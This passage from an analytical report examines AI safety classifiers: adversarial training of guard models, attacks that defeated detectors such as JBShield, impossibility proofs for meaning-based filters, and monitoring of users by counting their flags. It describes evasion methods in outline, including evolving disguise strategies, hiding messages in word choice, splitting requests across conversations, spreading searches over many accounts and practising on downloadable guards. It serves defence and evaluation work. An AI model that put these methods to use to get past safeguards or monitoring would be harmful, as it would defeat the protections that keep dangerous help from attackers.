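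The index combines four public tests with a new one that uses common jailbreak techniques. It doesn't search for weaknesses in each model, so it is also a static test. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with whatever classifiers those services run, but tests open-weight models on its own computers without any safety classifier. That is realistic, since an attacker who downloads a model can leave the classifier out. But if a closed model scores higher than an open one, the difference may come from its classifier rather than better safety training. For closed models, Artificial Analysis distinguishes blocks at the API from refusals by the model, but the overall score doesn't.

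## Can a classifier be trained to withstand search?

Training can make a classifier much harder to fool, but the gain is reliable only against the kinds of attack covered in training. In the strongest method, a program searches for inputs that fool the current classifier, the developer trains the classifier on those inputs, and the program then repeats the search against the new version. Many guard models instead learn from a fixed set of past attacks or of examples written in advance, like the synthetic data used to train Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

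### Stored attacks and attacks found during training

Let θ stand for the classifier's weights, r for a request, y for its correct label and L for the penalty for a wrong verdict. In a fixed collection, each request has a stored disguise x_r. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average penalty, where E means the average over requests:

min_θ E[ L(θ, x_r, y) ]

With the search inside the loop, the worst disguise that exists replaces the stored one:

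min_θ E[ max_{x ∈ K(r)} L(θ, x, y) ]

K(r) is again the set of prompts that keep the request intact. The attacker solves the inner problem (the max) and the developer the outer one (the min). With the first formula, the classifier can learn to recognise the stored disguises, and an attacker then only has to find another to evade it. In the second formula, the attacker chooses a new disguise whenever the classifier changes.

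Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the min-max problem for images, where the attacker may change each pixel by a small amount. If the worst-case penalty is close to zero for every image, no attack within that limit can work. Nobody can compute the true worst case for a large network, so they approximated it with a gradient-based search. Searches from many random starting points ended at similar penalties, which suggested the approximation was good. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, their network classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

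Mądry and colleagues' result held up under outside testing when most others didn't. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, without removing the images that fool the network. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other network kept 15%, even though the attacker could change each pixel only half as much. It had trained on stored attacks against an earlier network, plus quick one-step attacks. The two networks also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the search used in training.

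Accuracy of 47% is also modest, and it applies to only one kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against one kind can make a network more vulnerable to others. When they trained against three kinds at once, accuracy under attack was only 50% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues had kept 89% on the same set against a single kind. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports the same problem with attacks that stretch and bend the image.

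For text, where K(r) is hard to define and gradients help little, developers usually have a language model write the attacks. The attacker's skill then limits how much the training helps. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a language model became more robust when trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker than against a 7-billion-parameter one.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, used both kinds of training on a guard that checks web pages for prompt injections. They started with 177,585 fixed examples, then added a fixed set of attacks containing instructions to the guard itself. Because a real attacker can observe the guard and revise the attack, they finished by training the guard against a search program that keeps a record of what has worked and reads the guard's reasoning. A separate check discards any candidate that is no longer a genuine attack, which keeps the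 search inside K(r).

### How DARWIN trains its guard

In DARWIN, which Qi and colleagues published in July 2026, the attacker and guard evolve together. The attacker keeps a pool of disguise strategies, which grows from 50 to 200 as it collects new ones from public sources, combines old ones and revises those that fail. A strategy joins the pool only if it works on a small test model. During an attack, the attacker uses the target's responses to decide which strategy to add next.

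The guard starts as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and trains for 20 rounds of 500 examples each. In every round, the attacker gets up to 20 attempts to disguise each prompt so that the current guard misjudges it. The attacker also disguises harmless prompts, which make up 90% of the examples.

Training on disguised harmless prompts keeps the guard from treating all odd-looking text as an attack. The finished guard allowed 80% of the harmless prompts in JBB-Behaviors, which resemble harmful ones. A version whose harmless training prompts were not disguised allowed 59%, and one trained without any harmless prompts allowed 25%. Both versions caught more harmful prompts than the finished guard, so a developer who compared only recall would have chosen a guard that blocks more harmless prompts.

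Qi and colleagues report an average recall of 95.0% on nine public sets of harmful prompts. They also trained other versions with the same amount of data:

| Training | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard before further training | 84.7% |
| Fixed set of attacks, made with the final 200 strategies | 89.6% |
| New attacks against each version, 100 fixed strategies | 90.3% |
| New attacks against each version, 200 fixed strategies | 92.5% |
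| Growing pool that ignores the guard's responses | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0% |

The second and fourth rows use the same strategies, so the 2.9-point difference between them is the best estimate of how much generating attacks during training adds. Letting the strategies evolve against the guard adds another 2.5 points. The order fits the lesson from images, but the differences are small and the settings list only one random seed, so they could be partly due to chance.

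All nine benchmarks are also static. Qwen3Guard caught 98.2% of the prompts in HarmBench, yet DARWIN's attacker got 99.7% of HarmBench requests past it, using fewer than three queries on average. The new guard's 99.0% on HarmBench is therefore almost no evidence of how it would do under the same kind of search.

### Did the final guard face a fresh attacker?

Qi and colleagues ran two further tests, neither with a new adaptive attacker. In the first, they saved the attacker and the guard at seven stages and ran every attacker against every guard, with up to 60 queries per request. The attackers adapted to the guard's responses, but they all came from the same line that had produced the training data. The attacker with 150 strategies got past the earliest guard on 84% of requests, while later guards resisted early attackers better.

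The second test used 30 strategies from families excluded from training. The share of attacks that got past the guard fell from 54% for the earliest version to 26% for the last. A guard trained with a fixed pool of 50 strategies let through 49%, so some of what DARWIN's guard learned carries over to unfamiliar attacks. But these prompts were fixed in advance, and 26% is high for a guard with 95.0% recall elsewhere. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance, at least one of ten would succeed 95% of the time.

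DARWIN's guard still needs to be tested by an outside attacker, because DARWIN's own attacker defeated other defenders that had trained against an evolving opponent. *MAGIC* (2026) describes a system that trains an attacking and a defending language model in turn, and an earlier system called LSA does something similar. When Qi and colleagues used DARWIN's attacker on the published defenders, it succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three MAGIC models and on 92% against LSA's. These defenders are language models that refuse requests, not separate classifiers, but their training had the same structure as DARWIN's.

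Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, came closer to such a test. Their guard checks each action that an AI agent proposes and explains any refusal in text the attacker can read. Training revises a list of written rules and leaves the weights unchanged. It used 65 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks and an attacker run on Claude Sonnet 5. They then froze the rules and tested them on new tasks against an adaptive attacker run on a different model, GLM-5. With five attempts per task, the attack success rate (ASR) was 78.4% without a guard, 55.0% with the best competing guard and 14.1% with theirs.

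In all the training pairs, an outsider was trying to hijack an honest user's agent. The guard gave weaker protection on the same benchmark when the user was the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both agent and guard, the attack success rate fell from 54.9% to 24.5% for malicious users and from 66.3% to 6.3% for hijacking. The guard did much better on two other benchmarks with malicious users, so the weakness isn't consistent. The guard also receives a trusted copy of the user's real request, which makes hijacking easier to spot. A filter for weapons questions has no equivalent. Man and colleagues also designed the test attacker, so the result is encouraging but not independent.

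### Retraining after an attack appears

A developer can also accept that some attacks will get through and try to block each new kind quickly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six jailbreak strategies of the time. They took one successful example of each, had a language model write up to 1,000 prompts similar to it, and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these and harmless prompts. They set the threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, but refusals of harmless prompts still rose slightly in testing.

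The ASR fell by a factor of more than 240 on new prompts that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on prompts that used altered versions of them, such as Morse code in place of a simpler cipher. Much of the reduction came from the generated variants. Averaged over both sets, the ASR was about 12% when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed attacks and 1.3% when it trained on the full number of variants.

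Peng and colleagues chose those altered versions themselves, without feedback from the retrained guard. They say that attackers who know the method may find ways to exploit it. They also say that, in practice, a company would have to notice the attack, update the system before much harm occurs, and face a threat in which a single success isn't a disaster. The last condition is plausible when an attacker needs weeks of help with a weapon, but much less so when one answer is enough.

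*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes a more recent example of patching, against an attack that adds harmless text so that the guard judges the addition instead of the harmful part. For attack families included in the retraining, the share of attacks that passed fell from 69.4% to between 0.7% and 1.4%. The paper also tested a detector that needs no training and works from a list of known forms. It stopped every attack from the listed families but missed 23.2% of those from other families. A longer list would have caught them, but any list can still omit forms that attackers could find.

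A patch protects least against an attacker who has a search program rather than a single jailbreak, because the attacker can rerun the program on the patched classifier. UK AISI's verdict-only search, for example, still worked against a later version of Anthropic's classifier, even though Anthropic had developed defences against that attack. Rapid retraining works best against people who copy attacks, though it also makes new attacks harder to develop.

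### JBShield, broken and rebuilt

JBShield illustrates how a defence can pass an adaptive test and still be weak. It checks a language model's activations for two signals, one of harmful subject matter and one of a jailbreak, and blocks a prompt only if both exceed their thresholds. Its developers reported an ASR of 0% on Llama 3 8B, even against attacks adapted to it, but they didn't describe those attacks in detail or publish the code.

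Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, attacked JBShield again, this time with full access to the model and the detector. Their attack lowers the harmful-subject signal and weakens the model's tendency to refuse, but leaves the other signal alone. It succeeded on up to 53.4% of prompts against the detector, and on up to 30.7% when JBShield also altered the model's activations to steer it towards safe answers. These percentages exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate, so 53.4% means 47 successes from 100 requests. Recalibrating JBShield with more or fewer examples didn't help, and the attack success rate against the detector then ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%. The attack worked because JBShield requires both signals to be high, so an attacker can evade detection by suppressing either one.

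Their replacement measures how strongly the activations point towards refusal at three layers and five positions in the prompt. This gives a list of 15 numbers, f(x). It then calculates how unusual the list is compared with a group of known prompts:

d(x) = √( (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the group's lists, and Σ records how much the 15 numbers vary and how they vary together. The detector calculates d(x) for a group of harmless prompts and a group of plainly harmful ones, and blocks the prompt if both distances are above the threshold. This rule targets prompts that resemble neither group, like the successful attacks on JBShield. A plainly harmful request resembles the second group, so it passes and the model has to refuse it.

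Derya and Sunar also attacked their own defence with full knowledge of it. The best attack succeeded on 7 of 100 requests (95% confidence interval about 3% to 14%) and needed 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. To get past the detector, the attack has to make the model's activations look like those of a harmless prompt, which conflicts with the changes that stop the model refusing.

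That test covered only one family of attacks, strings added to the end of a request. The detector does worse on some older jailbreaks written in fluent language, as these detection rates show:

| Attack | JBShield | Rebuilt detector |
|---|---|---|
| Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield | about 0% | 100% |
| GCG (gradient-based strings) | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN (evolved, fluent prompts) | 97% | 72% |
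| PAIR (prompts reworded by a language model) | 77% | 58% |

JBShield had an advantage on the last three, because it had seen examples of each attack beforehand. Even so, an attacker facing the new detector would do better to reword the request than to optimise a string, and could achieve more than 7%. The thresholds also allow a false positive rate of about 5%, roughly fifty times the rate Anthropic chose for its own classifiers. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 81% of the attacks that had beaten JBShield, down from all of them at 5%. All the tests used one model, Llama 3 8B.

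### Why judging meaning cannot be complete

Some limits would remain no matter how good the training was. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) give two proofs about filters that judge text by its meaning. The first concerns requests or answers that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, implies that no method can correctly determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has some property, such as being malicious. Running the program may be the only way to find out.

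The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, so they add a second proof for answers of limited length. The second proof assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. For any permitted answer A and any forbidden answer B, some code turns B into A. A filter that sees only A can't detect whether the user can decode it into B, so it has to block A as well. The same reasoning applies to every other answer, so the filter must block everything or nothing.

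The proof applies to classifiers that must be certain, though, and real classifiers accept some errors. It also allows a code designed to turn one particular forbidden text into one particular innocent text, which an attacker can't construct without already having the forbidden text. Ordinary ciphers produce gibberish, which a filter can block if some false alarms are acceptable. If a classifier reads the prompt along with the answer, its input may include the instructions for the code. Current models make mistakes when they have to answer in code, although Glukhov and colleagues note that a model with access to software tools could apply a code exactly. The proof doesn't account for any of these limits or estimate how much effort an attacker would need.

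Their third argument, which is closer to practice, is that a user can ask for the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations, each part harmless by itself, and put them together afterwards. No filter that judges one conversation at a time can stop this without also blocking legitimate requests for the same parts. However, the attacker must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, which excludes many of the beginners that weapons classifiers are meant to stop.

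### When the filter is weaker than the model

Ball and colleagues proved that a fast input filter can fail to protect a slower model that solves time-lock puzzles. Their construction hides the puzzle in the choice of words. A language model normally picks among likely words at random, but the attacker uses an encrypted message to determine those choices. The resulting prompt reads like any harmless one, and the guarded model recovers the message from the words. The proof requires a purpose-built model, a much faster filter that can't see inside it, and harmless prompts varied enough to hide a message in. Ball and colleagues argue that the speed gap is realistic, because a filter as capable as the model would need as much compute to run and would raise the question of who checks the filter.

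They also prove that for any language model, there is another whose harmful answers no efficient output filter can tell from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. The harm must be something nobody can recognise efficiently from the text, such as a business plan whose bad effects appear only once someone carries it out. Instructions for a nerve agent are different, because they are useful only if a reader can understand them.

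Both results show that some combination of model and filter must fail. They don't give the number of queries or the cost of beating a particular classifier in front of a particular chatbot, and experiments suggest that a model much smaller than the chatbot can be a useful safeguard. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) first send each prompt to models with between 125 million and one billion parameters, then show those models' answers to a guard. Jailbreaks written for models of around 70 billion parameters often produce harmful answers from the small ones too. For two kinds of jailbreak, the method cut the guard's miss rate by an average of 32.4% compared with reading the prompt alone, although the effect varied widely. An attacker who knew about the small models could search for prompts that only the large one can interpret,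 with a time-lock puzzle as the extreme case.

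## What does this mean for someone deploying a classifier?

A company that runs a classifier should expect some attackers to get past it, however well the developer trained it. But an attacker who searches for a working prompt usually fails many times first, and a hosted service can record those failures. Much of the protection comes from acting on these records, which is difficult mainly because almost all the messages a classifier flags are harmless.

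### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%. The classifier will flag 95 malicious exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only one flag in 527 is correct.

A flag is still strong evidence. It raises the probability that an exchange is malicious by a factor of about 1,900, from one in a million to one in 527. The result is low because malicious exchanges are so rare. Even if a higher threshold cut the false positive rate to a tenth of its current value, with recall falling to 80%, only one flag in 64 would be correct.

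Odds like these can justify blocking a message, since a mistake denies a harmless user one answer, but not closing an account or calling the police. Checking every flag by hand to find the 95 malicious exchanges would take about 2,500 hours at three minutes per flag.

The 95% recall also depends on attackers not adapting. An attacker whose search has succeeded sends prompts that the classifier doesn't flag, so the company's best chance of noticing the attacker is during the search.

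### Counting flags per user

Say the 100 million exchanges come from 100,000 users who send 1,000 messages each. A harmless user can then expect 0.5 false flags. If false flags are independent, the probability of getting exactly n of them is about e^(−0.5) × 0.5^n / n!, which gives these totals:

| Flags on one account | Harmless users who reach this number, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 39,000 |
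| 2 or more | 9,000 |
| 3 or more | 1,400 |
| 5 or more | 17 |
| 10 or more | 0.00002 |

A company that closed accounts at the first flag would ban 39% of its harmless users. Only about one harmless user in six billion would get ten flags by chance, so ten flags look like near-proof of bad intent.

False flags cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of 16 combinations of AI models and agent software, reports significant refusal rates on routine biology tasks. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, 1,000 of whom are biologists who send 1,000 messages each, and the classifier flags 2% of the biologists' messages. The biologists would average 20 flags each, and about 995 of them would reach ten. If the other 99,000 users averaged 0.3 flags, bringing the total to about 50,000, practically none of them would reach ten. If the traffic also included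 100 malicious exchanges, those could bring at most about ten attackers to ten flags. A ban at ten flags would therefore remove roughly a hundred honest biologists for every attacker.

A count of a user's flags is more useful if the company compares users with others who do similar work and looks at what the flagged messages have in common. A biologist's flags probably come from many different questions over months, while a search produces small variations on one text, often within hours. The company can also respond in steps. One flag might block a message, several might slow the account down, and closing it might require a human reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), which describes practice among large AI developers, includes interventions that grow with the level of concern.

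### Attackers with many accounts

UK AISI recommends monitoring across queries as a defence against its own verdict-only search. This can work because the search learns from the difference between blocked and passed messages, so it has to keep triggering blocks that monitoring can detect.

Suppose a search makes 500,000 attempts and the classifier blocks half of them. The attacker uses up about 83,000 accounts if the company closes each one at its third flag, or about 25,000 if it closes them at the tenth. Even if each account were cheap, that many would cost more than the few hundred dollars UK AISI spent on queries. But closing accounts at three flags would also remove 1.4% of honest users, according to the table above.

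An attacker with enough accounts can defeat any simple count of blocks per account. If the 250,000 blocks were spread over 500,000 accounts, they would average 0.5 per account, the same as for a harmless user. The share of messages blocked would still be unusually high, because each account would have sent only one message. To hide that too, the attacker would have to send 999 harmless messages from every account, which would cost about $250,000 at the price per query that UK AISI paid.

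The company can make it harder to spread an attack across accounts by linking accounts that share a payment card or network address, or that send nearly identical text. Comparing text reduces privacy, because the company has to store everyone's prompts, including questions about illness, legal trouble and unreleased products. Some business customers won't accept a provider that keeps their prompts. Links can also be wrong, since a whole university may share one network address.

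A company that builds a product on another company's model may send all its customers' messages through a single account. That account would collect 500 false flags for every million harmless messages, and the model's provider couldn't tell which customers triggered them unless the company passed on an identifier for each user.

### Identity checks and informative refusals

No classifier can tell from the text alone whether someone asking how to break into a server has permission to test it. Anthropic makes this point about Claude Fable 5, whose classifiers sort cybersecurity requests into four groups. They are meant to block requests that mainly help attackers, such as writing ransomware, and allow plainly defensive work, such as fixing known flaws in code. The two groups in between are low-risk requests, which Anthropic expects to allow in many cases, and high-risk requests, such as writing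 code that exploits a flaw. Professionals hired to test a system's security do high-risk work every day, but Anthropic says it will block that work until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors.

Honest users also have requests blocked because of this uncertainty. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

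Identity checks could reduce the margin. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a system that sorts generated content into risk categories and checks whether the user has the verification each category requires, such as an affiliation with a research institution. *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues that a consumer chatbot and a platform for verified life scientists shouldn't be held to the same standard.

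Verification checks favour people with an institutional affiliation, which an independent researcher or a student may not have. The company also has to protect the identity documents it collects. Verification is a reason to relax some blocks, but the company still needs to monitor verified users because they can turn malicious or lose control of their accounts.

Hiding which layer refused a request, as McKenzie and colleagues advise, also makes refusals less helpful to legitimate users. A chemist who gets a bare refusal can't tell whether to reword the question or apply for access. The company can help by adding the same link to every refusal, whichever layer caused it, where users can appeal or apply for verification. Hiding details gives only limited protection, though, because UK AISI's search relied only on whether a message got through, which a usable product can't conceal.

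### Which attackers a classifier can stop

A good classifier with regular updates should stop most casual attackers, who copy a jailbreak from the internet, try it a few times and give up. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks in their tests partly because they expected companies to have patched the exact originals. They also warn that people stopped by one product can "shop around" for another. FAR.AI's cost estimates differed more than a hundredfold between products, so some of the misuse that a strong classifier prevents on one product may move to a competitor's.

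Bans and monitoring matter most against a persistent amateur, who will keep trying for weeks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. That is a success rate of 6.7% per attempt if attempts are independent. If the company flagged every failed attempt and closed the account at the third flag, the attacker's chance of success would fall from 50% to 19% per account. One example of a persistent attacker is the terrorist group Boko Haram, which trains its members in jailbreaking, according to reports cited in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

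A well-funded expert can write a search program, buy accounts and practise on substitute models. A company worried about such people should assume they will beat the classifier, and should limit what they would gain by doing so. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (August 2026) describes several measures besides monitoring, including access control and removing dangerous material from the training data.

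How important it is to stop experts depends on the subject. Sharma and colleagues designed Anthropic's weapons classifiers to stop amateurs who need help at nearly every step. For cyberattacks, Anthropic rates a jailbreak as more serious if it speeds up people who are already experts. A classifier that stops only beginners is therefore a weaker defence against cyberattacks than against amateur weapon makers.

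### Guards that attackers can download

Everything above about counting flags assumes that the attacker has to practise on the company's own system. If the company uses a guard model that anyone can download, an attacker can run the whole search on a private copy and send the product only the finished prompt, which looks harmless and raises no flags.

Renting a commercial filter only partly protects a company from adversarial search, because an attacker can open an account with the same vendor and practise there. The blocked attempts then appear in the vendor's records, which the company can't see. Before renting one, a company could ask whether the vendor looks for this kind of search and warns its customers.

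Attackers gain less from practising on a copy of a classifier if the company follows McKenzie and colleagues' advice to make its classifiers unlike any public one, or doesn't announce which guard it uses. Even then, attacks developed on other models may still work. A September 2026 episode of CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that also worked on leading commercial systems.

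If attackers can download the guarded model, they can run it without the classifier. The developer then can't monitor their traffic or close their accounts, and has to rely on what the model did or didn't learn in training.

### What to ask of an evaluation

A success rate is useful to a buyer only with the conditions attached. A credible report gives:

- what the attackers could see, and whether they could query each layer separately
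- how much they could spend, in queries, money and hours
- results from people and from search programs, both free to adapt to the defence
- results on requests that played no part in developing the attacks
- the false positive rate, measured at the same threshold as the success rate
- the exact version and settings, and the date of the test.

Small tests can't show that a classifier's false positive rate is low. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 6,000 harmless exchanges with no false flags to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.05%. A benchmark with 100 harmless prompts can't distinguish 0.05% from 2%. The harmless traffic should also resemble the deployer's, since a classifier that rarely flags harmless requests from the general public may still often block them from a biology company's staff.

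FAR.AI's leaderboard meets several of these conditions. Timm and colleagues report the model versions, the week of testing, the kind of access, their judge's error rates and how much reasoning each model did before answering. Models that reason more are generally harder to jailbreak. They screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and Grok and Gemini at a high one, so the difference can't explain why only Grok and Gemini failed. But they didn't measure false positives or run adaptive attacks.

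SecureBio tests models before release under AEF-1, a standard it helped write with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It tests versions as close as possible to the public release, with the same tools and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters, to learn what an attacker could do after getting past them. With both tests, a buyer can learn how hard a safeguard is to break and how much harm could follow if it is broken.

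GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, proposes that companies report much of this in the same form. Its seven recommendations include shared benchmarks, with results for each kind of biological risk and false positive rates on harmless prompts. Companies would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model is after a bypass.

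Beyond the list above, GovAI asks for a separate assessment of each major way a company offers a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. It also wants companies to say in advance how they will strengthen safeguards as models become more useful for biology, and to reassess those safeguards when someone finds a new weakness. The recommendations on legitimate research include trusted access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight if the company relaxes the model's own restrictions.

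GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test the model and its refusals, and leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It proposes a preliminary framework that combines all the layers into "safeguard levels", each adequate against a certain kind of attacker. A buyer is right to ask which attackers a system's safeguards are adequate against, but monitoring is hard to test from outside the company. An evaluator would need to run a long attack on ordinary accounts and see whether the company noticed.

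SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* presents a shared biology benchmark that scores models on both refusing dangerous requests and answering safe ones. The benchmark can still miss hazards that don't appear in a request's wording. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, some dangerous requests looked innocent because the danger lay in biological data, such as a genetic sequence. AI agents allowed to analyse the data sometimes recognised threats that simpler filters had let through.

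So far, companies have little obligation to meet any such standard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A success rate doesn't measure how much harm a success could do. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores on four questions:

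- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

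Reviewers can raise the total if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. They need this option because a devastating technique that took months of specialist work and remains secret scores low on the fourth question, which reduces its total. UK AISI's search would probably also have scored low on that question until someone published a working version, so a rating needs a date, as a success rate does.

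In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four questions. A common scale would help a company decide which reports to handle first and explain the decision to a government, but it won't settle who does the grading. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood red-teaming, so they have a reason to rate successful attacks low.

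### Reporting jailbreaks

Monitoring can miss attackers, so a company also needs to hear from outsiders who find weaknesses. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report a jailbreak. Both run reward programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, but participants must be accepted and sign agreements not to discuss their findings without permission. At Anthropic, this restriction applies even after the jailbreak is fixed. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Barton-Cooper says he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

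Anthropic's newer channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without a secrecy agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing, and warn other companies with the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar channels for other dangers, open all year and with rewards. They also want a public grading guide, an independent appeal, and secrecy agreements that end once the company has fixed the problem or had reasonable time to do so.

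In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house, modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade reports, alert every affected company at once and publish how long fixes take. Some parts of this system already exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, and the forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* gives jailbreaks as an example. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

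Google argues that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' work on rapid retraining supports this reply for attacks that people copy, but Google's objection has merit for attacks found by search. Disclosure is harder still for downloadable models. A secrecy period protects users while the vendor prepares a fix, but nobody can patch copies that people have already downloaded.

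Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers and would probably benefit from wider testing. But the case for shorter secrecy agreements is strong, because a company that buys a guard model can't protect itself from a weakness that the finder isn't allowed to mention and the vendor has no duty to reveal.

### Releasing a dangerous capability behind a classifier

Anthropic first gave its Mythos model to selected companies and government agencies so that they could find and repair weak systems before attackers had a comparable model. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* calls this a success, but says it depended on a single company choosing to act responsibly. Two months later, Anthropic released Fable to the public behind classifiers. Officials feared that people could bypass these safeguards and use the model's offensive abilities, and the US government soon restricted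 access.

People who favour such releases support wide access because most users are harmless and defenders need to find flaws in their own software before criminals do. Anthropic argues that if other widely available models can already find a flaw, it is better to let Fable find and fix it too. Withholding a capability may also gain only a little time, since the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025. On this view, an imperfect classifier is good enough if it keeps misuse difficult until defenders have caught up.

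The opposing argument is that a classifier hides a capability without removing it, so one universal jailbreak can expose most of that capability to everyone who learns the technique. Attackers may also break the classifier before defenders are ready, particularly in biology, where a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software patch. A company that earns money from the release also has an incentive to judge its own safeguards good enough.

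A classifier's usefulness depends largely on how harm grows with the number of people who get through. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and the safeguards stop 99% of them. If they are writing scam emails, the ten who get through do about 1% of the damage that all 1,000 would have done, which is a good result. If they are trying to start an epidemic and each of the ten has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one epidemic is 40%.

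For capabilities of the first kind, an imperfect classifier with good monitoring can justify a public release. For capabilities where a single successful attack could kill very large numbers of people, the evidence on adaptive attacks is too discouraging for a classifier alone to justify one. Restricting the capability to verified users, or leaving it out of the public model, is safer until the company can show that expert attackers with realistic budgets fail to get past the classifier.
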